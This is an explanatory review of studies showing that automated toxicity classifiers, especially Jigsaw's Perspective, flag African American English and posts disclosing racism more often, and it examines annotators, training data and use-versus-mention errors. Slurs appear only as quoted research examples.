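Sap and colleagues also tested whether information about dialect or race would change how annotators judged AAE. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate 1,351 tweets from the two labelled datasets. Five workers rated each tweet in each of three conditions. One group of 110 saw only the tweet, a second of 143 also saw its likely dialect, and a third of 81 saw the tweet with a line saying that the user was "likely Black/African American". About three-quarters of the workers were white.

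Everyone answered two questions: whether the tweet seemed offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

| What annotators saw | Offensive to you | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Both kinds of information significantly lowered the workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race significantly changed how offensive the workers themselves found the tweets.

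Workers in the second and third groups also read in their instructions that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, with the n-word and the suffix "-ass" as examples that are harmless in AAE. Some workers may simply have applied this rule, and the researchers mention that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing who wrote a tweet from the effect of being told how to judge it. It does show that the same tweet can get a different label depending on what annotators know, and Perspective's annotators saw comments without any information about the author.

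### Five datasets with the same tendency

Davidson and colleagues published their study at almost the same time. They trained a classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. Of the other three, two came from teams led by Zeerak Waseem and one from a team led by Jennifer Golbeck. They used logistic regression, which adds up weights for the words and short phrases in a tweet. They chose this simple method because they wanted to study the bias in the data, which they expected to carry over to other classifiers.

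The researchers selected users instead of single tweets. A user counted as an AAE writer if the Black-associated share averaged at least 0.8 over all their tweets, so one tweet like "Smh" could not determine how a user was classified. This produced 1.1 million tweets by AAE writers and 14.5 million by users whose language was mostly white-associated. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group and averaged the results. The table omits labels for spam and for racism.

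| Dataset | Label | AAE writers' tweets | Comparison tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta, 2018 | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

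In nine of the study's 11 comparisons, the classifiers flagged AAE writers' tweets more often than the comparison tweets. One showed no difference, and in the other, the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy dataset labelled 0.1 percent of AAE writers' tweets as racist, compared with 0.3 percent of the comparison tweets. Although feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled the second Waseem dataset, the classifier trained on it marked AAE writers' tweets as sexist twice as often as the comparison tweets.

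The two 2019 studies share two datasets and the same dialect model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If that model selects tweets with unusually heavy swearing, both studies have the same flaw. Davidson and colleagues also had no independent labels for checking how many of the flagged tweets were abusive.

### Swearing, slang and grammar

Removing or reweighting a few words might close much of the gap if classifiers mostly react to those words. But if they react to grammar, any sentence an AAE speaker writes could be scored as more toxic. Researchers have only partly succeeded in separating the effects of vocabulary and grammar.

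Davidson and colleagues repeated their test using only tweets that contained "n*gga". The gaps mostly shrank, and some reversed. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labelled 58 percent of AAE writers' tweets with the word as hate speech, compared with 65 percent of the comparison tweets with the word. It labelled almost all the rest offensive, so about 99 percent of each group's tweets got one label or the other. But the word appeared in 2.25 percent of AAE writers' tweets and 0.15 percent of the comparison tweets, so flagging it no matter who used it affected AAE writers 15 times as often.

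The word "n*gga" can explain only a small part of the gap in the first test. The classifier gave one of its two negative labels to 22.2 percent of AAE writers' tweets and 8.4 percent of the others, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet containing the word, that would account for only 2.1 points. By a similar calculation, "b*tch", which appeared in 1.7 percent of AAE writers' tweets and 0.5 percent of the others, would add 1.2 points. Together the two words explain at most about a quarter of the gap. Other swear words, slang, spelling, subject matter or grammar must account for the rest.

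Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, looked at swearing more broadly. They trained newer classifiers, based on the language model BERT, on the Davidson and Founta datasets and ran them on 50,000 tweets with an AAE estimate of at least 0.9. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning.

The Davidson classifier labelled 98.6 percent of these tweets as offensive or hate speech before the change and 66 percent after it. The share that the Founta classifier labelled abusive or hateful fell from 95.7 percent to 56.5 percent, and most of the drop was in "hateful". So swearing mattered a great deal, but more than half the tweets still got a negative label without it. One edited tweet read "Nah you my man bruh". The Davidson classifier labelled it offensive and the Founta classifier labelled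 it abusive, although it is friendly and contains no swear word.

Some of the remaining labels may be due to imperfect editing. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 of the edited tweets by hand, they found that 78 percent had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023), in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated this part of the study and confirmed that replacing swear words reduces negative labels. But the size of the reduction depended heavily on the replacement words, and Harris and colleagues had not described theirs in enough detail to copy. Neither study edited SAE tweets in the same way, so we can't tell from the results how much of the gap between the dialects comes from swearing.

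To examine grammar, Harris and colleagues searched their 50,000 tweets for phrases such as "finna" (about to), "he be" and "ain't nobody", which they sorted into four categories. In the three larger categories, the Davidson classifier labelled between 27.9 and 28.7 percent of tweets as offensive, compared with 28.5 percent of all 50,000. The fourth category had only 138 tweets, too few to support a conclusion.

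This result suggests that one more grammatical marker does not raise the risk for a tweet that is already full of AAE. It does not show that grammar makes no difference, because every tweet in the sample already counted as strongly AAE, and those without a listed phrase could easily contain AAE grammar that the list missed, such as a dropped "is". The researchers recommend testing directly whether AAE grammar scores worse than SAE grammar.

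To separate the influences on Perspective's scores, Resende and colleagues took 500 tweets, half of them AAE, and counted swear words, other kinds of vocabulary, parts of speech, and expressions from *Black Talk*, a dictionary of AAE with more than 1,800 entries. They scaled each count from 0 to 1 and estimated its relationship to the score while holding the others constant. The coefficient was 0.86 for swearing, 0.22 for dictionary expressions, and 0.05 for belonging to the AAE half of the sample. All three were statistically significant, so swearing didn't fully explain the difference in scores between AAE and other tweets.

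The study reports that leaving out swear words made no significant difference to its results, which is hard to reconcile with what Harris and colleagues found. Part of the reason may be that much of its material consists of film reviews and interviews, where people probably swear less than on Twitter.

The dictionary count is also a weak measure of AAE. In the interviews, white speakers from Ohio used about one "AAE expression" per sentence, just as African-American speakers did, so many entries must match words that everyone uses. Counting parts of speech also captures little about grammar, because it finds a verb in both "she works" and "she be working".

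The in-group use of slurs is a separate problem from swearing. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews results from HateCheck, a 2021 set of short test sentences. The four classifiers tested, two of them commercial, handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but were right on only 18 to 40 percent of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. One such sentence uses the n-word to express love for the writer's friends, calling them the closest thing to family. Another celebrates the fight for queer rights, so the problem isn't specific to AAE. But the n-word is common enough in AAE that its speakers encounter the problem often.

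A cleaner test of how grammar affects toxicity scores would use sentences without swearing or slang. Ghimire's online demonstration includes two suitable pairs: "She at the library studying" with "She is at the library studying", and "I ain't bothering nobody" with "I am not bothering anyone". A few hundred pairs like these would measure the effect of grammar better than millions of unmatched tweets.

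### Jigsaw's reply and later tests

In August 2019, Jigsaw's chief operating officer, Dan Keyserling, responded to the findings of Sap and colleagues in an interview with Fortune (Vanian, 2019, *Google’s Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem*). He welcomed the research and said Jigsaw was working with the researchers to improve Perspective. He said "the technology will never be perfect" and accepted that the tool was susceptible to bias, but maintained that Jigsaw had made great progress in reducing it.

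Keyserling pointed to Jigsaw's progress in reducing bias against comments that mention identities such as "gay" or "black", but this does not necessarily help someone who writes a comment in AAE that mentions no identity. Keyserling did not say where Perspective's annotators came from, or whether Jigsaw would start telling them an author's likely dialect or race. The article gives no figures from Jigsaw on AAE.

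Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, so the scores from December 2018 may not apply to later versions. Hartmann and colleagues argue that outsiders could measure the model's biases but not trace them to a source, because Jigsaw disclosed too little about its data and annotators.

The 2024 study by Resende and colleagues offers some evidence that a gap remained. Perspective gave a fifth of tweets with at least one expression from the AAE dictionary a score of about 0.55 or higher, compared with 0.25 or higher for a fifth of tweets without any. The evidence from other kinds of text was weaker. In interviews, sentences with these expressions did not consistently score higher in Perspective, and a speaker's race had no significant effect after controlling for vocabulary and grammar. In YouTube film reviews, the difference in Detoxify's scores was negligible. Classifiers may treat AAE differently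 in a calm film review than in a tweet, and news comments could resemble either.

The researchers also compared pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score had more AAE expressions in 77 percent of pairs and fewer in 12 percent. In the film reviews, the figures were 48 and 37 percent. These results combine toxicity classifiers with programs that measure whether a text sounds positive or negative, and the test for similar meaning was loose, so they are only modest evidence of bias in toxicity scores.

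Ghimire tested toxic-bert, an open model trained on comments that Jigsaw released for a public competition. The test used 10,000 AAE and 10,000 SAE tweets from Blodgett's collection. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for SAE, which Ghimire reports as 1.8 times higher. The identity hate score was low for both groups, at 0.046 for AAE and 0.005 for SAE, but it was nearly nine times higher for AAE.

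The median AAE tweet in this test still scored only about 0.05, so a minority of tweets with high scores pulled the average up. For a site that uses a threshold, the size of that minority matters more than the average. Ghimire found that toxic-bert flagged more AAE than SAE tweets at every threshold between the extremes. Ghimire counts these as false positives by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, but acknowledges that nobody had checked. Toxic-bert's documentation now recommends Detoxify instead, which this test did not cover.

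In 2026, Sabadin and colleagues still cite the two 2019 studies as their main evidence that classifiers penalise AAE, and their own new tests compare languages, not varieties of English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports new tests on matched AAE and SAE tweets, but it measures which personality traits language models attribute to the writers, not toxicity scores.

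Some research on Perspective's treatment of AAE can continue after it shuts down, because Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Other researchers can sort these texts by dialect.

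## Are posts about racism flagged more often?

Posts about racism are flagged more often, at least when the writer describes having been the target of it. Researchers call such a post a disclosure. The writer might report that a neighbour saw them unlocking their own front door and called the police, or that a guard followed them around a shop. People write disclosures in every variety of English, and many of the writers aren't Black, so a bias against AAE can't be the whole explanation.

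In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (2024), Lee, Gligorić and colleagues ran real posts from a neighbourhood-based social media platform through five moderation algorithms from major online platforms, including the newest large language models available at the time. The algorithms disproportionately flagged posts disclosing encounters with racism for removal as toxic.

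That finding depends on what the researchers compared disclosures with. A classifier might give a high score to any account of a bad experience, including a complaint about a driver who swore at the writer over a parking space. Lee (2023), in *Won't you be my neighbor?*, a doctoral thesis on the same subject, drew on millions of neighbourhood posts and compared disclosures with negative posts that had nothing to do with race. Algorithms flagged the disclosures more often, so unpleasant subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference.

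The comparison alone cannot show which feature of a disclosure causes the higher flagging rate. Disclosures name racial groups and sometimes repeat slurs, and the writers may be angrier than people complaining about parking. A disproportionate rate also doesn't mean the algorithms flagged most disclosures.

These posts have an advantage over the tweets in the dialect studies. The writers say what happened to them, so researchers don't need a statistical model to guess anyone's race or dialect. But the finding covers only targets of racism. In a study of how people disclose everyday racism on social media, Yang, Tagore and Foucault Welles (2025) note that its effects vary with a person's role and the setting. Classifiers may treat a bystander's account differently from a target's.

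### People flag them too

Users also flagged disclosures for removal disproportionately often, according to Lee and colleagues. This weakens a common defence of automated moderation, that a person makes the final decision. The New York Times left rejections to its staff because the software might be biased, but that protects commenters only if the staff don't share the bias. Trained moderators with written rules may well do better than neighbours who flag whatever bothers them.

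On a neighbourhood platform, the moderators may be neighbours. Vice reports that Nextdoor's software picked very active users as moderators and let them choose others, which can reinforce a neighbourhood's existing divisions. When both the software and several users flag a post, a moderator may treat the flags as independent evidence that something is wrong with it. The flags aren't independent if the users and the people who labelled the software's training data were reacting to the same uncomfortable subject. A classifier later trained on those users' flags would tend to flag posts about that subject too.

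In a follow-up experiment, Lee and colleagues found that merely seeing a disclosure suppressed gave Black Americans a more negative view of the community and their place in it. In a thesis, Lee likewise found that third parties felt more alienated from both the community and the platform.

This result complicates the case for filtering by toxicity. Jigsaw defines toxicity partly by whether a comment drives people away, but removing a comment can also drive people away. A site that counts only the readers upset by a disclosure will miss those upset by its removal. The experiment tested suppression that people could see, so it is weaker evidence about downranking, which readers seldom notice.

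The researchers also found that reframing the platform's guidelines reduced silencing among people across the political spectrum. Americans disagree along party lines about how common racism is, so a change that worked only on liberals would do little in a conservative neighbourhood. The thesis had instead proposed an intervention based on empathy.

The wording of guidelines could matter because people who flag a post usually need a reason. A rule against "divisive" posts, for example, seems to cover a complaint about a racist neighbour, while a rule that explicitly allows members to describe discrimination doesn't seem to give anyone a reason to flag it. A platform can easily change the wording and show it to everybody at once. But people might respond by flagging less of everything, including racist attacks, so a platform that tries this should check how flagging changes for both those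 attacks and descriptions of discrimination. Rewording the guidelines also doesn't change a classifier the company has already trained.

### Reporting an insult and making one

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that bananas are yellow uses the word "bananas", and someone who says that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, apply this distinction to hateful language. Take these two sentences, invented for illustration:

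- "Get out of here, you ape."
- "My neighbour told me to get out of here and called me an ape."

When someone says the first sentence to a Black person, they use "ape" as a racist insult. The writer of the second mentions the insult in order to report it. Readers notice the difference immediately, but a simple classifier may not. Logistic regression, the method that Davidson and colleagues used, turns the sum of the weights into a score *s*:

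log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *b* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + …

Here *b* is a starting value and each *w* is the weight of a word or phrase. Suppose *b* is −2, "get out" has a weight of 1, "ape" has a weight of 3 and everything else has a weight of 0. Both sentences then total 2, for a score of 0.88. The classifier could learn a negative weight for "called me", since people often use the phrase to report insults. With a weight of −0.5, the second sentence would score 0.82, still above Talk's default threshold of 0.8. A much more negative weight would also lower the score of a real attack, such as "You called me a liar, you ape."

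A neural network can learn to distinguish reporting an insult ("called me an ape") from making one ("you ape"), but only if the two are labeled differently in its training data. The Wikipedia comments used to train Perspective's forerunner were not labeled this way, so a program that reproduced those labels perfectly would still treat a report of an insult as an insult.

Disclosures resemble attacks in other ways. The writer usually has to name a racial group to explain why the treatment was racist, and classifiers often treat these names as signs of abuse. The writer may also name the offender's race, and a sentence like "White people on this street keep doing this to me" resembles a hostile generalisation. Many writers are angry, and some swear. Their posts can be rude about the person who mistreated them without attacking anyone for their race.

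Some flags may be correct by Jigsaw's standard, since its instructions to annotators could cover a calm account of racism that readers would rather avoid. Training a classifier to recognize quotation would not correct labels that annotators chose because they disliked the subject.

### How often classifiers confuse the two

Gligorić and colleagues measured this confusion in counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or false claims. Such replies often repeat the claim they reject. One reads, in part, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes", which includes the whole statement it answers. Across 1,826 pairs of statements and replies, some of them about vaccines, the longest run of words shared by both averaged 3.4 words.

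The researchers tested several classifiers on hateful statements and on expert-written replies to such statements. A good classifier would flag all the statements and none of the replies. Perspective appears three times in the table because they tested three of its scores. ToxiGen HateBERT and the RoBERTa classifier are open models for detecting hate, and GPT-4 is a language model from OpenAI.

| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged | Hateful statements caught |
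|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24% | 22% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21% | 67% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20% | 63% |
| RoBERTa hate speech | 18% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 80% |
| Perspective, insult | 4% | 39% |

Perspective's toxicity score flagged one in five replies to hateful statements as hateful, and it missed more than a third of the hateful statements themselves. ToxiGen HateBERT flagged the replies slightly more often than the statements they answered. Perspective's insult score rarely flagged a reply, but it missed 61 percent of the hateful statements, so switching to it would mostly reduce flagging overall.

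The percentages are consistent with a small test set of 90 replies and 90 hateful statements. One in five replies would be 18, and the researchers give a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. A test set this size is enough to show that the problem exists, but not to rank classifiers with similar results.

A separate test supports the explanation that classifiers confused use with mention. The researchers asked GPT-4 whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language, and it mistook mention for use in 20 percent of the replies to hate. When it made that mistake about a reply to hate or misinformation, it labelled the reply harmful 15.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent when it recognised the mention. But some replies may have been harder to understand, which would produce the same correlation.

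Changing GPT-4's instructions provides stronger evidence. When the researchers explained the distinction, gave examples and had the model reason step by step before deciding, it wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of the replies to hate, down from 8.9 percent. The share of hateful statements it caught fell only slightly, from 80 to 77.6 percent. The examples and the explanation each helped on their own, but the full combination worked best.

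Two other results may matter to people who describe racism, though both still need to be checked on posts that disclose it. Among replies to hate, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29 percent of those with quotation marks and 7 percent of those without. These appear to be two replies out of seven and six out of 83, which is too few to rely on, but replies to misinformation showed a similar gap, at 25 and 10 percent. The researchers suggest that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe. If the pattern holds for disclosures, accounts that quote an abuser's exact words could be the most likely to be hidden or removed.

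The other result, which comes only from the replies to misinformation, is that the models made fewer mistakes when the writer condemned the claim in strong terms, such as "fake" or "lying". Software meant to encourage calm discussion might therefore make more mistakes when a person reports a racist remark without comment, trusting readers to see what is wrong with it, than when the person denounces it.

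The counterspeech replies in this test mostly argue against general claims about a group, while a disclosure tells readers what happened to one person. The study lists personal testimony as another kind of writing in which people have to mention harmful language, but did not test it. Three of its researchers, Gligorić, Durmus and Jurafsky, also worked on the neighbourhood study, so the two studies aren't fully independent. They use different material, though, and the counterspeech test suggests a mechanism for what the neighbourhood study found.

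### Can software tell them apart?

Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media*, tested whether a classifier could separate racist remarks from people's recollections of them. A microaggression is a subtle, often unintended slight, such as telling a woman that she is pretty for a Black girl. The researchers called such remarks "acts" and accounts of experiencing them "recalls". They collected 2,000 acts and 1,264 recalls about Black people from Reddit and a Tumblr site where people post their experiences.

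Fifteen people, six of them Black, attended workshops and then labelled posts at home. When the non-Black participants disagreed with each other, the researchers followed the Black participants' labels. For example, all the Black participants recognised a question about why Black people are "so good at sports" as an act of racism, but two of the others didn't, because it sounded like a compliment. According to the study, every post received at least three labels, which is hard to reconcile with 15 people labelling about 300 posts each.

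The researchers trained classifiers on 1,680 posts, with equal numbers of acts and recalls, and tested them on another 420. Older methods, most of which relied on word counts, got between 55 and 73 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Three neural language models did much better. BERT got 91 percent right, XLNet got 92 percent, and RoBERTa got 95.4 percent, or about 19 mistakes in 420 posts.

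The researchers estimated how much each word pushed RoBERTa towards one answer. Words such as "friend", "husband", "manager" and "office" pointed to recalls, because people describing an incident say who was there and where it happened. One woman wrote that a photographer at her mostly white university had offered her a free coffee to pose as the cheerful Black woman in a group of strangers. Acts tended to generalise about Black people, often as questions, and "why" was one of the strongest signs of an act.

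Insulting words were less useful for telling acts from recalls because they appeared in both. Acts compared Black people to gorillas, and recalls described being compared to an ape. Both also mentioned crime, intelligence, athletic ability and sex. This overlap helps explain why classifiers that count words do badly and why a general toxicity score can penalise someone for reporting a remark.

The 95.4 percent figure probably overstates how well the model would do on a real site. The researchers used different search phrases for acts and recalls, and mostly searched different forums. For recalls, they searched for phrases such as "As a black woman" in places like a forum for Black women, and for acts, phrases such as "black people" in forums for jokes and unpopular opinions. A model could therefore do well partly by detecting these differences in how the posts were collected. The older methods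 did poorly, though, which suggests that the search phrases alone weren't enough to tell acts from recalls.

The model also sorted posts into only two categories, which were equally common. A moderation system would receive mostly posts that are neither acts nor recalls, along with open racism, arguments about racism and posts that combine an account with an attack. Some acts also look like recalls, such as one person's story in the collection about almost being robbed, told to make a point about Black people. A model that relies on the signs of a personal story could let such posts through, and it might misclassify a disclosure that opens with a question like "Why do strangers keep touching my hair?"

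Even so, the study is good evidence that these mistakes can often be avoided, because the models usually found enough information in the text to classify a post correctly without knowing who wrote it or what came before it. Reclaimed slurs can be harder to classify from the text alone because so much depends on the speaker, whereas someone disclosing racism normally explains who said what to whom. Developers can teach a model to use that information, either with labelled examples, as Gunturi and colleagues did, or with better instructions, as Gligorić and colleagues did. Neither method eliminates mistakes, and people could learn to present abuse as a quotation.

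### When subject and dialect combine

Bias against disclosures of racism and bias against AAE can affect different posts. If a classifier wrongly flags "The manager followed me around the store because I'm Black", the problem is the subject, since the post is in SAE. "They late again", written about a bus, is in AAE and has nothing to do with racism, so an error there would come from the dialect. Teaching a classifier to recognise reported insults wouldn't help with the bus post, and removing every difference between AAE and SAE scores would still leave disclosures in SAE at risk, including those by Asian or Jewish writers reporting abuse.

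Some posts about racism are also written in AAE, such as "The manager be following me around the store because I'm Black", where "be following" means that the manager does this regularly. Little is known about how classifiers treat these posts. The dialect studies did not separate disclosures from other tweets, and neither Gligorić and colleagues nor Gunturi and colleagues sorted their results by dialect. Gunturi and colleagues' recalls probably include some AAE, given the forums they came from.

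The two effects could add up. As a hypothetical example, suppose an ordinary complaint scores 0.3, writing it in AAE adds 1 on the scale used in the formula above, and making it about racism adds 1.5. The AAE version would score 0.54 and the SAE disclosure 0.66, both below a site's threshold of 0.8, but a disclosure in AAE would score 0.84. Researchers who tested dialect and subject separately would find no post over the threshold, even though the site would flag posts by Black writers who described racism in AAE.

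The effects of dialect and of disclosing racism could also overlap. Davidson and colleagues' classifier flagged nearly every tweet containing "n*gga", whether or not the tweet was in AAE. If a quoted slur already puts a disclosure near the top of the scale, writing it in AAE can't raise the score much further. Researchers could test this by writing each post as a disclosure and as a complaint about something else, each in both AAE and SAE, and comparing how often a classifier flags each of the four versions.

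## Why do the scores differ, and how much of the difference is error?

A classifier may score one group's posts higher because of the text it was trained on, because of the people who labelled that text, or because it has no information about who is speaking. The group's posts may also contain more of what most readers call rude, in which case the higher scores would be accurate by those readers' standard. Measuring the gap doesn't show which of these causes it.

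### Identity words in abusive text

An early Jigsaw classifier gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the classifier's 127,820 training comments from Wikipedia. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments, and there were too few harmless uses for the classifier to learn that the word alone does not make a comment toxic.

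In the researchers' test set, which came from the same source, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic training comments and 0.5 percent of all training comments. If the training set had the same share of toxic comments as the test set, about 58 percent of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). A program with no other information would therefore be right more often than not if it labelled such a comment toxic. The word "black" appeared in 0.7 percent of toxic comments and 0.6 percent of all comments, so only about 11 percent of the comments containing it were toxic, which is close to the average. But some of those comments must be about the colour, so the figure may hide a larger imbalance in comments about Black people.

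The researchers then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly. For each word, they added enough passages to bring the share of comments containing it that were toxic down to the average. They did this separately for short and long comments because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained another classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen passages. They tested the classifiers on 77,000 sentences made by putting different identity words into templates such as "I hate all ___" and "I am a ___ person, ask me anything".

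Adding the harmless uses made the false positive rates for different identity words more alike. The sum of the gaps between each word's rate and the overall rate fell by 29 percent, whereas adding random passages slightly increased it. The classifier still ranked ordinary Wikipedia comments about as well as before. Since the random passages didn't help, the experiment is good evidence that the imbalance in the training text caused part of the bias.

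Jigsaw later used this method on Perspective. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) compares the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, which showed much less bias against words such as "gay". But Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for "black", and the scores for that word did not improve. A harmless template sentence containing "black" scored higher than a harmless sentence with another identity word in 76 percent of pairs with the first version and 82 percent with the sixth. The harmless sentences still scored below the toxic ones almost every time, so a well-chosen threshold could have separated them.

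A classifier might score "they late" higher than "they're late", and identity words can't explain the difference because neither sentence contains one. A classifier could also learn to associate words common in AAE with toxicity, as it can with identity words, if most of the training comments that contain them are labeled toxic. It is harder to tell whether such labels reflect what the comments say or how the annotators read them.

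### What annotators know and believe

An annotator who doesn't know that "his ass" can mean "him" may take a neutral sentence for a crude one. The best evidence for this is a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, in which annotators objected to fewer AAE tweets after learning the likely dialect or race of the author. But the researchers did not test whether the annotators understood AAE. A more direct test would compare annotators who speak AAE with those who don't.

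The closest substitute is to compare annotators by race. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) did this in two studies. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, of which five were in AAE, five vulgar and five anti-Black. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rating each post. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE in either study.

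This counts against the theory that bias comes from a shortage of Black annotators. It doesn't refute the theory that annotators misunderstand the dialect, since many Black Americans don't speak AAE and some of those who do consider it improper in public. The researchers had also chosen the five AAE posts in the larger group's study to be free of vulgar words, so there was little for anyone to object to.

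The researchers also measured annotators' beliefs. One scale measured racist beliefs, meaning the denial of racial inequality or resentment of minorities. Annotators who scored high on it rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and AAE posts as slightly more racist (0.09). The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings of anti-Black posts and less than 1 percent for AAE posts.

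Annotators' racial attitudes are a good explanation for classifiers that miss attacks on Black people, but a weak one for classifiers that flag AAE. The abstract presents the two findings together, and Sabadin and colleagues repeat them that way in 2026, which wrongly suggests they are equally strong.

Raters' politics mattered somewhat more in the study with 571 posts, where the AAE posts could include swearing and slurs. Conservatives rated these posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, especially when they contained "n*gga". Raters' belief that there is one correct way to use English was not significantly associated with their ratings of AAE in either study.

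### Different raters, different comments

Google and Jigsaw researchers ran a much larger test on news comments. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three groups of Americans rate 25,500 comments from a defunct commenting platform. One group was African American, another was LGBTQ, and the control group was neither. Five people from each group rated every comment, using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Two-thirds of the comments were chosen because they mentioned Black or LGBTQ people.

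Overall, the African American raters were no more or less likely than the control group to call a comment toxic. They were slightly less likely to see an insult and more likely to see a threat, with odds about 1.4 times as high. But many disagreements cancel out in these averages. For 12.4 percent of the comments, the two groups' average ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale, with each group giving the higher rating about equally often. Of these comments, 71 percent mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those where the averages matched exactly.

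Two comments show what the groups disagreed about. One described a man who "waved a flag of treason" and shot two police officers, and sarcastically predicted that people would call him mentally ill instead of a terrorist because he was white. All five control raters found this toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Perspective scored it 0.78. The other comment remarked that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was Black and the victims were white. None of the control raters found that toxic, but all five African American raters did, and Perspective scored it 0.38. A classifier trained on the control group's labels alone would have learned to flag the complaint about racial double standards and pass the insinuation about Black criminals.

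The researchers picked these extreme cases from the 100 comments with the widest disagreement. Any two groups of five people would disagree somewhat by chance, and the researchers don't say how much. But the company that recruited the raters admitted only people who answered at least 75 percent of its screening questions correctly. This selected people who already shared Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, so the groups may have differed less than the public does.

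The classifier trained on the African American raters' labels ranked ordinary news comments slightly better than the one trained on the control group's labels, but it ranked the HateCheck sentences worse.

### A score without a speaker

The missing context matters most for reclaimed slurs, where the same words can be friendly or hateful depending on who wrote them. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 members of targeted communities about posts containing the n-word, an anti-gay slur or "b*tch". Each annotator judged posts containing a slur their own community had reclaimed. They said whether they would want software to report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the community, and then if the author didn't.

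The researchers compared Perspective's identity attack score for a post with the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. The table gives the average difference between the two, so a lower number means Perspective's scores were closer to the annotators' judgement.

| Slur | If the author belongs to the community | If the author is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Anti-gay slur | 0.31 | 0.30 |
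| "B*tch" | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word fit the assumption that an outsider wrote them. None of the 100 such posts scored below 0.40. One of the worst mismatches was a cheerful post about getting drunk with friends, written in AAE with the habitual "be". Perspective scored it 0.74 higher than the share of annotators who would have reported it if a Black person had written it.

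The assumption about the author made little difference for the other two slurs, so Perspective did not score all reclaimed words the same way. The samples are also small, with six people judging the n-word posts. The researchers recruited participants through networks such as Black in AI and say the results may not apply to anyone else. The researchers also chose posts that Detoxify had rated highly toxic or not toxic, leaving out the middle of the range.

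Perspective could also miss context within a post. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation did not mention. If someone quoted a long string of abuse and only then explained that a stranger had shouted it at them, the explanation might not have affected the score.

### What outsiders cannot untangle in Perspective

Researchers can test some of these causes without Jigsaw's help. They can replace "gay" with "tall" in a sentence and see whether the score changes. They also know that Perspective did not use the commenter's identity, because its design did not allow it to.

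The training data could contain AAE with toxic labels because the annotators misunderstood AAE, because they understood it and disliked it, or because the AAE in the training comments came mostly from quarrels. The finished classifier would behave in much the same way in each case. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know who the annotators were and have the comments they rated. As Hartmann and colleagues noted, Jigsaw disclosed too little about either.

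As a workaround, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared Perspective's scores with ratings from different kinds of annotator. For AAE posts, the scores correlated more strongly with racism ratings from annotators who believed in correct English than with ratings from those who didn't. They also seemed to correlate slightly better with white annotators' ratings than with Black annotators', but that difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers call this a pilot study. Even a clear result would not show who labelled Perspective's training data, because a classifier that responded only to swearing would also agree best with the people who most dislike swearing.

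### Could the higher scores be right?

Jigsaw defines toxicity partly as rudeness. If one group swears more than another on a platform, a classifier that works perfectly will give that group higher scores on average, so unequal scores alone are not evidence of error.

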